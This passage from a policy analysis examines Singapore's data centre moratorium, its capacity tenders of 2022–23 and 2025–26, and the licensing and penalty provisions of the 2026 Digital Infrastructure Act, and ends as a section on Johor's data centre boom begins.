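Companies that already had approval could still build, and several had obtained it shortly before the pause. *Singapore's data centre market at a crossroads* (The Business Times, March 2019) reported that Equinix, Digital Realty, ST Telemedia and at least two other operators had secured JTC plots in the previous few months. In a 2019 article carried by Magzter, analysts at the brokerage CGS-CIMB expected more than 380 MW of new capacity between 2019 and 2022, including 150 MW from Facebook's first data centre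 in the region. That is about 95 MW a year, compared with 35 MW a year between 2015 and 2018.

Singapore therefore had a building boom during its moratorium. AirTrunk, an Australian operator, opened a campus in Loyang, in eastern Singapore, in 2020. According to PSP Investments' *Asia Pacific cloud goes sky high*, the campus started with 30 MW, and a second phase was under construction on a site designed for more than 60 MW. JLL lists three more openings in 2021, by Equinix, Digital Realty and ST Telemedia, followed by Google's third data centre in August 2022. Facebook (now Meta) was due to open one in 2023.

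The pause did not limit how companies used their existing data centres. They could fill empty halls and replace old servers with more powerful ones, as long as the building's power supply could handle the load.

Ministers used the pause for a review, which took longer than planned. In February 2021 Chan expected to share the results that year. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) announced in January that the review was complete and that Singapore would be "more selective". In March the government promised a tender by the second quarter, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), and the tender opened on 20 July. No company won capacity until July 2023, four years after the pause began.

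He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, later asked what breakthroughs in efficient cooling Singapore's companies and research institutes had made during the moratorium. MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024) cited the ministry's consultations, the tender and a new standard for running data centres at higher temperatures in the tropics. It named no breakthrough by any company, and the main result of the pause was a way of choosing among applicants.

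### Did the pause cut growth or delay it?

Official totals for Singapore's data centre capacity rose by 40% between 2021 and 2024, although the government made no new awards in that period until July 2023.

| Date | Official total | What the government was counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 1,000 MW | IT capacity available in more than 70 operating data centres |
| May 2024 | 1,400 MW | Computing capacity in more than 70 data centres |
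| February 2026 | More than 1,400 MW | Total data centre capacity |
| September 2026 | More than 1,600 MW | Total capacity, including 200 MW awarded in August |

The 2021 total comes from MTI and the 2024 total from EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*. Projects from before the pause explain most or all of the 400 MW increase between the two totals, since the 768 MW approved in those years was more than enough to supply it. Growth then nearly stopped, as MDDI's figure in February 2026 was almost the same as EDB's 21 months earlier.

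A data centre takes several years to go from approval to operation, so a pause on approvals affects the number of buildings only some years later. In Singapore, the effect came after 2023, when previously approved projects were running out and the first tender winners had not yet opened their data centres.

Data centres' electricity use also rose, from 3.40 TWh in 2020 to about 6.5 TWh in 2024. That is an increase of 91%, or about 18% a year, while the pause and its after-effects were supposed to be holding the industry back. Lianhe Zaobao's *陈杰豪：数据中心不求容量越多越好 重在创造更大价值* reports the 2024 figure from Tan Kiat How's statement to parliament, which put it at more than a tenth of national consumption. That share is near the bottom of the 10–16% range that capacity figures suggest.

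At an average PUE of 1.5, 6.5 TWh a year corresponds to about 495 MW of running computing equipment, roughly 35% of the official 1,400 MW. Even after 2024, companies could therefore expand their computing considerably without new buildings, but newcomers could not easily rent the unused capacity. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* cites a 2022 ranking by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, which put vacancy in Singapore below 2% and found that prices had risen since 2020. Vacancy measures unlet space, so it can be low even when customers leave much of the power in their rented halls unused.

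The pause did more than delay growth, since no burst of approvals has followed it. The government released 280 MW through the two tenders between 2019 and 2026, or about 40 MW a year, compared with 61 MW a year approved in the first half of the 2010s. At the rate of some 154 MW a year in the period Chan gave, it would have approved about 1,075 MW over the same seven years.

The gap of nearly 800 MW is too crude to measure the policy's effect. Some capacity came through other routes, and even without a pause, the grid or the carbon targets might have forced ministers to slow down. On the other hand, AI would have increased demand from 2023. The industry's own estimate was lower. Wong Wai Meng, chairman of the trade body SGTech, said in 2022 that Singapore had forgone investment that could have produced 200 MW. Wong had also headed Keppel Data Centres, which had an interest in more permits,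 so he is unlikely to have deliberately understated the loss over the three years his figure covers.

The pause cut approvals, and those granted since have not yet made up the difference. The pause had much less effect on how much computing was done in Singapore, at least until 2024. Some of the investment Singapore lost went to Malaysia and Indonesia, where operators were already announcing projects in 2022.

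### Did capacity grow by 60% in four years?

In October 2026, during the debate on the licensing law, Louis Chua cited a 60% rise in data centre capacity in four years and asked what part it had played in electricity prices, according to CNA. A 60% rise matches the official totals of about 1,000 MW in 2021 and 1,600 MW in September 2026, but those totals cover different things and are closer to five years apart than four.

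The 2021 figure was for operating data centres. The 2026 figure includes August's 200 MW, according to The Straits Times, but eWeek's *Singapore's AI Infrastructure Push* notes that this is future capacity. Without the 200 MW, the increase is about 40%, and nearly all of that increase had happened by May 2024.

Even the 40% increase may be an overestimate. If officials count capacity when they award it, the 1,400 MW reported in 2024 could include the 80 MW from the first tender, none of which was running. Without that 80 MW, the increase would be 32%. Private counts are lower still, though they often leave out data centres that companies run for themselves. In June 2024, *Singapore on Track to Reach 1GW of Operational Data Centre Capacity* (Caillavet, 2024) reported that Singapore was about to become a 1 GW market.

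Chua was asking about electricity prices, so capacity is the wrong measure. It includes data centres that have not been built and therefore use no electricity. The near-doubling of actual consumption between 2020 and 2024 would have made a stronger case.

### The pilot tender, 2022–23

IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022) described the first call for application as a trial in which companies could propose their own ideas. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) set out three groups of criteria.

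Sustainability was the first criterion. A winning data centre had to reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower at full IT load and earn a Platinum certificate under Green Mark, Singapore's rating scheme for buildings. The applicant also had to show that it would use efficient servers and work with customers to keep those servers busy. It had to explain how it would use renewable energy and invest in newer sources such as hydrogen or solar walls to offset its emissions, but there was no minimum share of green power.

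The strategic test covered how a proposal would strengthen Singapore as a hub for data centres and international connectivity. For the economic test, applicants listed their planned investment and spending, and any other business they would bring, such as research or product development. IMDA did not publish weights for the three groups of criteria.

Before the launch, the law firm Rajah & Tann reported market information that each winner would receive 10–30 MW and a ten-year lease, but warned that the terms might change. Jabez Tan of the consultancy Structure Research told Data Center Dynamics, in *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers*, that the emphasis on connectivity favoured companies such as Equinix, Global Switch and Digital Realty, which rent space to many customers and link them to networks and cloud services. Tan thought companies that build for a single giant cloud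 customer would find it harder to stand out.

That forecast was only partly right. The government received more than 20 proposals, and in July 2023 it provisionally awarded about 80 MW, 20 MW more than planned, to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Digital Realty, which had reportedly applied for 60 MW, got nothing, according to Data Center Dynamics. Two of the four awards involved a cloud company or a very large internet company, and GDS, a Chinese operator, had no data centre in Singapore at the time.

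EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) explained the choice. The winners would use liquid cooling, support new submarine cables, bring AI computing capacity to Singapore and make economic commitments beyond the buildings. EDB also praised them for linking their Singapore sites with data centres abroad. The government was treating Singapore as the small, well-connected part of a larger regional system.

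IMDA has since made all four awards final, according to IMDA's *Pilot Data Centre*.

### The second call, 2025–26

In July 2023 the government aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months. It launched the second call 29 months later, in December 2025, and chose the winners in August 2026. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) offered at least 200 MW, and possibly more for new green energy sources.

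| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Closed | 21 November 2022 | 31 March 2026 |
| Winners announced | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Capacity planned | About 60 MW | At least 200 MW |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk–ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
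| Maximum PUE at full IT load | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green power | A plan, with no minimum share | At least 50% from listed pathways |
| Server efficiency | "Best-in-class" equipment | Equipment that meets a 2025 national standard |
| Location | No single site | Jurong Island |

The new rule on green power was the largest change. Under the pilot, a company could offset its emissions. Equinix (2024) describes its new building as "covered by renewable energy", which usually means buying renewable power or certificates to match consumption. The second call instead required at least half of the power to come from the listed sources. According to EDB, all four winners promised more than half.

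The pilot's PUE limit was easy for new data centres to meet. Most new ones worldwide already had a PUE of 1.3 or lower when the pilot opened, according to iTnews Asia. By early 2026, Singtel's data centre company Nxera was running a site in Tuas, in western Singapore, at 1.25 without a tender requiring it to, according to JTC's *Nxera opens multi-tenanted data centre*. AirTrunk has designed its second Singapore campus for 1.20, according to DCNN's *AirTrunk secures S$2.25bn green loan for Singapore DC*. A limit this easy to meet can exclude poor proposals, but it does little to help rank the good ones.

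The pilot's published criteria did not mention AI, although officials welcomed AI capacity when they announced the results. The second call listed strategic value first and asked applicants how they would strengthen Singapore as a trusted hub for technology such as AI. Sustainability moved from first to last in the list, but its minimum requirements became stricter.

All four winners in 2026 had a long record in Singapore. Digital Realty had three data centres there, Equinix five, ST Telemedia six and Keppel eight, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. Together they had 22 of the country's 70 or so. Keppel also has 1,900 MW of power plants on Jurong Island, and its energy business will import biomethane for the government's pilot, which makes it easier for the group to meet a requirement to find green power.

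An operator with no base in Singapore won in the first round but not in the second. One round is not enough to show a bias towards incumbents, and the government has not published the losing bids. But an established operator can point to existing customers, cables and research partners, which helps it meet both the strategic and economic tests.

### From award to a working data centre

Tender awards are slow to add computing capacity. Equinix broke ground in November 2024, 16 months after its award, and expects to open the nine-storey, 20 MW building in the first quarter of 2027, about three and a half years after winning.

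GDS's share of the pilot went to DayOne, formerly its international arm. DayOne confirms in EDB's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center* that its award came from the pilot. Construction of the 20 MW site began in July 2025, and the company planned to have the first phase ready in 2026, according to AgroSpectrum's *Singapore's DayOne unveils global data center for pioneering renewable energy initiatives* (2025). That would be about three years after the award.

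The first 80 MW will therefore begin reaching customers roughly seven years after the pause started. If the 2026 winners take as long as Equinix and DayOne, their data centres will open between late 2029 and early 2030. They may take longer, because the 2026 awards are still provisional, Jurong Island has no similar data centre park yet, and each winner has to arrange green power as well as a building.

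In 2028, 18 to 24 months after the August 2026 awards, the government will review whether it needs a third call. If it then held one, took nine months to choose winners and gave them at least three years to build, the new capacity would open around 2032.

A company that misses one round thus has a long wait, and it cannot tell how much capacity the next will offer. Several MPs proposed an overall cap during the October debate. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Tan Kiat How rejected the proposal, saying that a cap could hold back economic growth and that the government had no specific plans for more capacity. The ministry said in September that future growth could come from upgrading existing data centres as well as from new ones (MDDI, 2026). The lack of specific plans leaves the government free to respond to events, but it makes planning harder for anyone who is not already in Singapore.

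### A judged tender, an auction or a queue

Singapore's tender resembles what economists call a beauty contest, in which officials pick the proposals they like best instead of selling permits to the highest bidder or granting them in order of application.

A queue is the easiest allocation method to run, and Singapore's system before 2019 was closest to a queue. Companies asked for land as their projects came up, and the country's total of 768 MW built up one project at a time. A queue gives a wasteful data centre the same priority as an excellent one that applies on the same day. It also rewards companies for applying before they know whether they will build, a problem Britain is trying to fix in its queue for grid connections.

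In an auction, the government would instead fix the amount of capacity and let companies bid for it. The permits would go to the companies that expected to earn the most from them, and the state would receive the money. Officials would not need to judge whether one company's promised research laboratory was worth more than another's submarine cable, and losing bidders would know why they had lost.

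Scarcity could make a permit very valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre in Singapore can charge S$50 more per kilowatt each month than it could if anyone were free to build. On 50 MW, that would be worth 50,000 × S$50 × 12 = S$30 million a year. Keppel expects to invest more than S$1 billion in its 50 MW, or over S$20 million per megawatt, and a company prepared to spend that much would probably pay something for permission to do so. The published criteria for the two tenders cover investment, research and partnerships but include no price for the capacity itself, so the state takes its share of the scarcity value as commitments from the winning companies.

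The argument for a judged tender is that a bidder's profit can differ from its benefit to the country. A data centre serving overseas video users might outbid one that hosts systems for hospitals and banks, yet use the same electricity and perhaps bring less to Singapore's economy. The government can also ask for things that have no market price, such as a new cable route or a trial of an untested fuel. Officials may learn from reading 20 detailed proposals. Data Center Dynamics described the pilot as an incentive for the industry to develop radical technologies, with a scarce building permit as the prize.

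The government could keep many of these advantages in an auction with entry conditions. It could require a PUE of 1.25, half the power from green sources and a minimum amount of capacity for local users, and then sell permits to the highest qualifying bidders. Officials don't need to judge bids on anything they can write down as a requirement. But an auction cannot easily account for benefits that nobody has thought of in advance, and the government explicitly invited those in the pilot.

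Bidders in a tender have a reason to promise too much, because the jobs and research they offer may take ten years to deliver, whereas the winner of an auction pays up front. The new licence should make these promises easier to enforce. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, advises investors and buyers to account for the promises, as well as the green energy obligations, in any deal.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the government chooses, because neither tender has produced a completed site and there is no public record of whether companies keep their commitments. EDB and IMDA assess proposals "holistically" and describe the winners' strengths in general terms, without publishing scores or individual commitments. During the October debate, the MP Choo Pei Ling suggested a standard public framework for tracking what types of commitment companies had made and whether they had kept them. This would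 not reveal trade secrets, and it would test the main argument for a judged tender, that officials can pick projects worth more to the country than those a tender decided on price would select.

In an auction with only four winners per round, a few rich companies could bid for everything, and an operator might buy permits mainly to keep out rivals. Limiting each bidder to one award would help, and the government seems to have done something similar in 2026, when it gave each winner exactly 50 MW. A judged tender is defensible for a country releasing only 200 MW every few years, but the case for it would be stronger if the government published its scoring weights before the next call and reported the results afterwards.

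### The Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme

A company can also ask for capacity without entering a tender, through the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. When EDB announced the second call, it described the tender as the "primary mechanism" for allocating capacity and the scheme as being for companies with "uniquely differentiated value propositions" whose projects would bring "transformative and outsized" strategic and economic results. Companies could contact IMDA and EDB together about the tender, but were to contact EDB alone about the scheme.

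EDB's description of the scheme gave no quota, deadline or efficiency requirement, and it did not define "transformative". A company makes its case and the government decides, which has some practical advantages. Tenders come years apart, and a large AI company choosing a location for a new regional centre may not wait until 2028. It may also be unwilling to describe its plans in a competition against its rivals. Some opportunities are one of a kind, and an official would learn very little by comparing them with three ordinary data centres.

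The same freedom makes the scheme hard to check. In a tender, officials can compare competing offers for the same 50 MW, but in a private negotiation they see only one, from a company with an incentive to say it could go elsewhere. Companies that expect a better deal privately may also offer less in their tender bids, and any power they receive through the scheme is unavailable for the next tender.

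The new licensing law reduces one of these risks. According to The Business Times, it will require operators to meet the strategic and green energy requirements of both the scheme and the tenders. The government can use the law to hold companies to their promises, but the law does not help anyone judge whether the government asked for enough.

The capacity that has appeared outside the two tenders may be significant. ST Engineering, which did not win in the pilot, broke ground on its fourth Singapore data centre in June 2024 (Low, 2024, *Speech by SMS Low Yen Ling at ST Engineering Data Centre Groundbreaking*). Nxera's Tuas site did not come from a tender either.

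AirTrunk is the clearest case of an operator gaining capacity outside the pilot. It has committed to three sites in Singapore with a total IT load of 180 MW, according to EDB's *AirTrunk celebrates 10 years in Singapore with new HQ*. The campus it opened in 2020 accounts for a little over 60 MW. Equinix and DayOne hold 20 MW each of the pilot's 80 MW, so AirTrunk and ByteDance can have won at most about 40 MW, even if Microsoft received almost nothing. AirTrunk must have obtained the remaining 70 MW or more in some other way, and that is nearly as much as the whole pilot awarded. It may have had approval from before the pause, taken over an existing site or used the scheme. The government's published totals do not separate these routes, so they don't show how much of Singapore's new capacity has gone through open competition.

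## The operating licence under Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Act

Singapore's tenders control who can build new data centres but do not apply to existing ones. The Digital Infrastructure Act, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026, covers both. Until then, no Singapore law had dealt specifically with how data centres use electricity and water, as the MP Dennis Tan pointed out in parliament, according to CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

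The Act was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The minister sets its start date by notice in the Gazette, the government's official journal, and no notice seems to have appeared. Licences are due to become mandatory by mid-2027. Existing operators get six months from the start date to apply, so the Act will have to start around the turn of the year if that period ends in mid-2027. The Bill that Parliament published on 8 September 2026 has 71 sections. The Straits Times' account of the debate mentions no changes to them, so the Act probably keeps the same section numbers.

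### Two licences

The DC licence concerns the resources a data centre uses, and the major foundational digital infrastructure (FDI) licence concerns how reliable and secure it is. A company may need both.

| | DC licence | Major FDI licence |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the Bill | 23–42 | 7–22 |
| Who needs it | Operators of data centres with a critical IT load of 3 MW or more | Providers of data centre services from sites of 10 MW or more, and cloud providers earning at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore |
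| Data centres for the owner's own use | Covered | Not covered |
| Companies based abroad | Covered if the data centre is in Singapore | Covered if they serve users in Singapore, even from abroad |
| Main duties | Meet efficiency requirements, report regularly, keep to the licence conditions | Protect the service, plan for recovery, report incidents |

MDDI defended the major FDI licence by citing three failures. A power surge in February 2023 tripped a data centre's cooling and interrupted a cloud service for several hours. In October 2023 another cooling failure disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours, causing 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail. A data centre fire in September 2024 affected online shops and other digital platforms. None was a cyberattack, so the existing Cybersecurity Act was unsuited to preventing them.

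The Straits Times reported that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres are large enough to need the major FDI licence. A bank that runs a 12 MW data centre only for its own use needs just the DC licence. The revenue test for cloud providers uses a three-year average and counts only revenue from users in Singapore. It covers companies that rent out computing power or a platform for running software, but not companies that sell finished software. A business renting out accelerators by the hour could therefore qualify, while one selling chatbot subscriptions probably would not.

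This licence carries the Act's heaviest penalty, up to ten years in prison for refusing a minister's order under section 18 without a reasonable excuse. The minister can order any person or organisation to act against a threat to a major service if the threat seriously and imminently endangers national security, the economy or certain other public interests.

The DC licence has more bearing on how much computing capacity Singapore has, because IMDA will use it to allocate megawatts.

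### Who needs a DC licence

Section 23 makes the operator responsible for getting the DC licence. The operator is whoever controls the data centre's operating, maintenance or environmental policies. If several companies share that control, the operator is the one with the most authority. In a shared building, the operator will normally be the company that runs the halls. An AI developer that rents 20 MW in someone else's data centre would not need a licence.

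The 3 MW threshold applies to a whole facility, which can be a group of structures. A company with three 2.9 MW buildings on one campus would probably need a licence, but it might not if the buildings were in different parts of the island.

Section 3 exempts four groups:

- the government, for data centres that it runs in its own premises
- public authorities, on the same terms
- universities, polytechnics and the Institute of Technical Education, for data centres dedicated to research and development
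- telecoms, electricity and gas licensees, for data centres that support their licensed activities

CNA reports that Dennis Tan questioned the exemptions for government bodies. These exemptions do not cover a ministry's data in a commercial data centre. The research exemption could matter more for AI, since it has no size limit. A university could run a 50 MW AI cluster without a DC licence if the whole facility served research, although it would still need land and a grid connection. The minister can also exempt anyone else by an order in the Gazette.

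### Applying for capacity

Section 24 puts into law the two ways companies already obtain new capacity. IMDA can invite applications through a competitive process, such as the tenders. It can also use a non-competitive process for applicants whose business is likely to be of "significant economic or strategic importance" to Singapore, or to contribute significantly to its digital economy. This process resembles the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, though "significant" is easier to meet than the "transformative and outsized" results that EDB asked for.

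A company's whole business in Singapore counts in the non-competitive process, so a cloud provider could support its application with a new engineering office. IMDA must still make regulations on how the competitive and non-competitive processes work. The Bill does not set a total capacity, and its explanatory notes allow for periods when no capacity is available to allocate.

IMDA can refuse an application or a renewal if it considers that granting it would be against the public interest or might threaten national security. The Bill defines neither term. An applicant that disagrees can ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister.

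Section 25 separates what IMDA must consider from what it may consider. It must look at:

- the applicant's experience and ability
- the data centre's energy and water efficiency
- whether the decision would be against the public interest

IMDA may also consider where the electricity comes from, whether the company will capture or offset its emissions, and how the data centre would affect Singapore's climate commitments. It may consider economic value too, but must then take account of EDB's opinion. This division between required and optional factors suits existing data centres, whose owners did not receive scarce capacity in return for promises under a tender.

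Foreign companies can hold a licence, but they need a place of business or registered office in Singapore. At least one director or manager must normally be a citizen or permanent resident of Singapore, or be ordinarily resident there.

### The megawatts in the licence

Section 26 requires every DC licence to state the critical IT load at which the data centre may operate. A figure such as 50 MW, which used to describe a design or an award, becomes a legal limit, and existing data centres will also have such a limit.

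Under this limit, a company licensed for 20 MW can replace its servers with faster ones as often as it likes. If it rebuilds its electrical plant to supply 30 MW, it will need IMDA's agreement to use the extra 10 MW. The government expects some future growth to come from upgrading existing buildings, so the limits in those buildings' first licences could determine how much of that growth needs permission.

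Operators will therefore have reasons to dispute the megawatt figure. An operator that plans to expand will want the highest figure its design can justify, while one close to 3 MW or 10 MW may prefer a lower figure that keeps it below a threshold.

Critical IT load means the power a building is designed to supply, but IMDA can reduce the licensed load as a punishment while the building's design stays the same. The reduced figure can then only work as a limit on the power the equipment actually draws. The Bill has no rule on how to measure that draw, or on whether a brief peak above the limit would be a breach.

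IMDA also decides how long each licence lasts, and the Bill sets no minimum. An operator must normally apply for renewal at least a year before its licence expires, and the old licence continues while IMDA decides.

### Conditions, and changes to them

Section 27 allows IMDA to attach any conditions it chooses, to every licensee, to a class of them or to a single company. It also lists examples, which include the payment of regular fees and the following:

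| Condition | What it could mean for a tender winner |
|---|---|
| Start operating within a set period | Open within four years of the award |
| Deliver promised business activities | Staff the research centre described in its bid |
| Fund a low-carbon energy project in Singapore | Pay for a plant and draw power from it by a set date |
| Deal with emissions from other electricity | Capture the carbon, or buy approved international credits |
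| Import electricity | Buy power from a named project abroad |
| Limit the use of an energy source | Take no more than half its electricity from fossil gas |

IMDA can change any condition later. It must normally give its reasons and allow at least 28 days for comments, which it has to consider but may reject. It must then give the operator a reasonable time to comply. If something has seriously harmed the integrity of the data centre's operation, IMDA can change a condition immediately, without notice.

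The power to change licence conditions lets IMDA respond when technology or the climate targets change. A lender financing a building for 20 years may see it less favourably, because the conditions could be stricter by year five. MDDI has said the law gives investors "clarity and predictability". The Act guarantees a procedure, but predictability will depend on how sparingly IMDA uses its powers.

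### Selling a licensed data centre

Section 28 requires an operator to get IMDA's written approval before transferring its data centre licence. An operator also needs IMDA's consent to give up its licence, and must normally give six months' notice.

The Act does not require approval for the sale of shares in a company that holds a licence, although other laws may. If an investor reaches 5% of the shares or votes, or gains the power to determine the company's policy, the company must tell IMDA within seven days of finding out. A buyer could therefore take over the whole company, licence included, and IMDA would learn of it afterwards. IMDA could then respond only with its general powers, such as changing the licence conditions or revoking the licence on public-interest grounds.

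Several companies told the government that 5% was too low, since a pension fund can own that much without influencing how a data centre runs. MDDI kept the figure, which it described as common in finance, telecoms and energy, but promised simpler reporting for deals that do not affect control.

### An imagined operator that breaks a promise

Suppose two companies bid together in a tender and win 50 MW. They promise to open within four years, to take no more than half their electricity from fossil gas, and to employ 100 researchers in Singapore within five years of opening.

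IMDA first gives the bidders in-principle support. They then form a joint company, which becomes the applicant and must take on every promise in the bid. Its DC licence states a capacity of 50 MW and makes the three promises licence conditions. Because the company will rent space to others in a site above 10 MW, it also needs a major FDI licence. Neither licence provides land or a grid connection, so the company must obtain both separately.

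The data centre opens on time. The company must normally report every year on whether it is meeting its conditions, and IMDA can require an audit of the report. Five years after opening, the report shows 30 researchers instead of 100.

Before IMDA can use its powers under section 39, it must give the company 14 days' notice and a chance to respond. It must also take account of EDB's opinion, because the broken promise is an economic one. IMDA could then do any of the following:

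- censure the company
- change or add conditions
- shorten the licence
- reduce the licensed load
- suspend the licence for up to a year, or revoke it, if the cause is grave enough

It could also impose a financial penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

That penalty depends on the company's turnover. If it rents out all 50 MW at an assumed price of S$250 per kilowatt a month, its turnover is 50,000 × S$250 × 12 = S$150 million a year, and the maximum penalty is S$15 million. If each researcher costs S$200,000 a year, the company saves S$14 million a year by not employing the missing 70, so one penalty would cancel little more than a year's savings. Whether IMDA can fine the company again the next year probably depends on how it words the condition, so it would do better to require 100 researchers every year than by a single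 date.

Cutting the load from 50 MW to 40 MW would cost the company more, S$30 million a year in lost rent at the same price, but it would also hurt tenants who had done nothing wrong. Revocation would hurt them most. It could take effect about four weeks after IMDA's first warning, and the Bill has no procedure for moving customers' servers out. The Act's strongest sanctions are therefore hard to use on a full data centre, and refusing to renew the licence, with about a year's warning, is probably the more credible threat.

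The penalty is based on the turnover of the licence holder, not that of its whole group. A cloud provider that licensed its data centre through its main Singapore business could therefore face a much larger fine than a joint venture with one building.

As a separate remedy, IMDA can order a company that breaks the limit on fossil gas to hand over carbon credits for the excess emissions. Suppose the data centre runs half full at a PUE of 1.25 and so uses about 274,000 megawatt-hours a year. If a shortage of biomethane makes it take 80% of its power from fossil gas, it exceeds the limit by about 82,000 megawatt-hours. At 0.355 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the excess emissions are about 29,000 tonnes, and IMDA can order the company to hand over that many credits.

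IMDA can also recover what the company saved by breaking the limit, up to:

C − (D + E + F)

C is what electricity would have cost if the company had complied, and D is what it did cost. E is what the company spent on the credits, and F is anything it repaid IMDA for buying credits on its behalf. If we assume that green power costs S$60 more per megawatt-hour and credits cost S$25 each, the company would save S$4.9 million on electricity and spend S$0.7 million on credits. It would then owe up to S$4.2 million more, which leaves it about as well off as if it had complied. IMDA would have to add a financial penalty, which it can do, for the company to lose money by breaching.

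The company has 14 days to ask IMDA to reconsider any of these decisions. It then has 30 days to appeal to the minister, who may consult an expert panel but need not follow its advice. The company must normally comply with IMDA's decision while a request or appeal is pending. The minister's decision is final, and the Bill provides no appeal to a court.

An operator with no licence could face a smaller fine than a licensed operator that breaks its licence conditions. The maximum fine for operating without a licence is S$100,000, plus S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. A full year of daily fines would come to S$3.65 million, a small sum for a data centre earning S$150 million a year. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they took part in the offence, or knew of it and failed to act. An unlicensed newcomer would also struggle to get land and power.

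### What operators asked for

According to w.media's *Singapore to impose PUE requirements on all data centers* (2026), the government announced in February 2026 that efficiency rules would cover existing data centres, but gave no PUE figure. It still had not set one when the Bill passed. MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), which opened the consultation on 1 July, argued that voluntary measures had made data centres more efficient but could not produce consistent results across the industry. The ministry received 25 responses in three weeks.

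The owners of older buildings worried most about PUE, because replacing a cooling system while customers' servers are running is slow and risky. MDDI promised to settle the timetable with them before it finalised the rules. Tan Kiat How acknowledged in the debate that older data centres would find the requirements harder to meet. Two MPs asked whether the government would help pay for upgrades.

Under the Bill, IMDA can set different efficiency requirements for different classes of operator, so a data centre built in 2005 need not meet the same PUE limit as one built in 2027. IMDA can't punish a company that has a reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. However, it must consider efficiency again at every renewal, so a data centre that first got a generous limit could still have trouble keeping its licence.

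Some companies thought six months was too short to work out whether they needed a licence and then apply. MDDI replied that the six months covered only the application, and that anyone who applied in time could keep operating until IMDA decided. It will set separate deadlines for meeting the technical requirements.

Another worry was section 35, which requires operators to make sure that IT equipment meets any energy-efficiency requirement, even if a customer owns the equipment. MDDI has put off such requirements and will consult before it sets any, but it left the duty in the Bill. Operators may therefore want to add efficiency terms to customer contracts now, since those contracts can last for years.

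Companies also asked whether the conditions on clean energy and economic commitments would apply to them. MDDI answered that these conditions generally would not apply to existing data centres, because they follow from promises companies make to win capacity. This is a statement of policy, and section 27 contains no such limit, so a later government could add the conditions to an existing data centre's licence after the usual notice.

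During the consultation, cloud companies pointed out that a data centre serving only its operator's cloud business works differently from one that rents space to many customers. In response, the government added this distinction to the Bill's definitions and plans separate security codes for the two kinds.

### From landlord to regulator

Before the Act, the government controlled data centres mainly through the land it leased to them, which gave it much more power before construction than afterwards. A lease is a contract, so the government couldn't normally change its terms before it ended, and taking back a working data centre would have been an extreme response to a breach such as a missed hiring target.

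The DC licence applies throughout a data centre's life, on private land as well as JTC land, and IMDA can tighten it over time. Its sanctions start with a reprimand, so IMDA can respond to smaller failures. Tan described the requirements as a "clear floor" that the government would raise when practical, according to CNA.

The Act also benefits companies because applicants, unlike those that JTC turned away during the pause, can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

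The public may not get much more information than before. Section 60 makes it an offence, with some exceptions, for officials to disclose what they learn through the Act about companies' business affairs. IMDA can publish such information if the company consents or when carrying out the Act requires it. The public record suggested by the MP Choo Pei Ling, showing which companies had kept their promises, would have to fit within those exceptions. The government could avoid the problem for future awards by making consent to publication a condition of bidding.

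### Which chips, and which models

The Bill does not mention artificial intelligence, accelerators or the training of models, so the licence would be the same whether a building held AI chips or bank records. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100, a 50 MW licence would cover a little under 40,000 of those chips.

Only the energy efficiency requirement concerns the equipment inside the data centre. Depending on how IMDA writes it, this requirement could favour newer chips, which do more computing per unit of electricity, and so increase the AI computing that each licensed megawatt supports.

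Without a licence condition about AI, IMDA would have no ground for asking what a tenant was training. Its officers can demand documents, and can inspect equipment with the occupier's consent or a warrant, but only to check compliance with the Act and the licence or to investigate a breach. In an emergency, the minister can require information about the computers behind a major service, but only to protect the service from disruption.

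Three provisions could allow IMDA to use the licence to govern AI computing. IMDA can refuse a licence on national-security grounds, consider "any other matters" relevant to an application, and impose any conditions it decides on. On a literal reading, it could ask applicants how many accelerators they planned to install, or require them to report very large training runs. However, the duties and codes of practice for data centre licences concern energy and water, and the government presented the licence to parliament as a sustainability measure. An operator could use these points to argue against the literal reading in an appeal to the minister. Proposals to use the licences for AI safety have come from outside the government, which has announced no such plan.

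Licence conditions on AI are more likely to come from a company's own promises. If a tender winner had offered cheap computing to local researchers, for example, that offer could become a condition of its licence. IMDA could then penalise the company for supplying too little AI computing, but would have no rule limiting how much it supplied.

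## How demand moved to Johor

Johor, the southernmost state of peninsular Malaysia, faces Singapore across a narrow strait. It had almost no data centres in 2020. By mid-2026 it had about 1,110 MW in operation, roughly as much as private analysts count in Singapore, whose stock took more than a decade to build. Some of the boom, which followed Singapore's pause, is demand that Singapore turned away, though people often describe all of it that way. Companies plan to build far more in Johor than Singapore could have hosted, and demand also grew in the same few years because of AI and because Chinese companies were looking for capacity abroad.

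### From 10 MW to 1,110 MW

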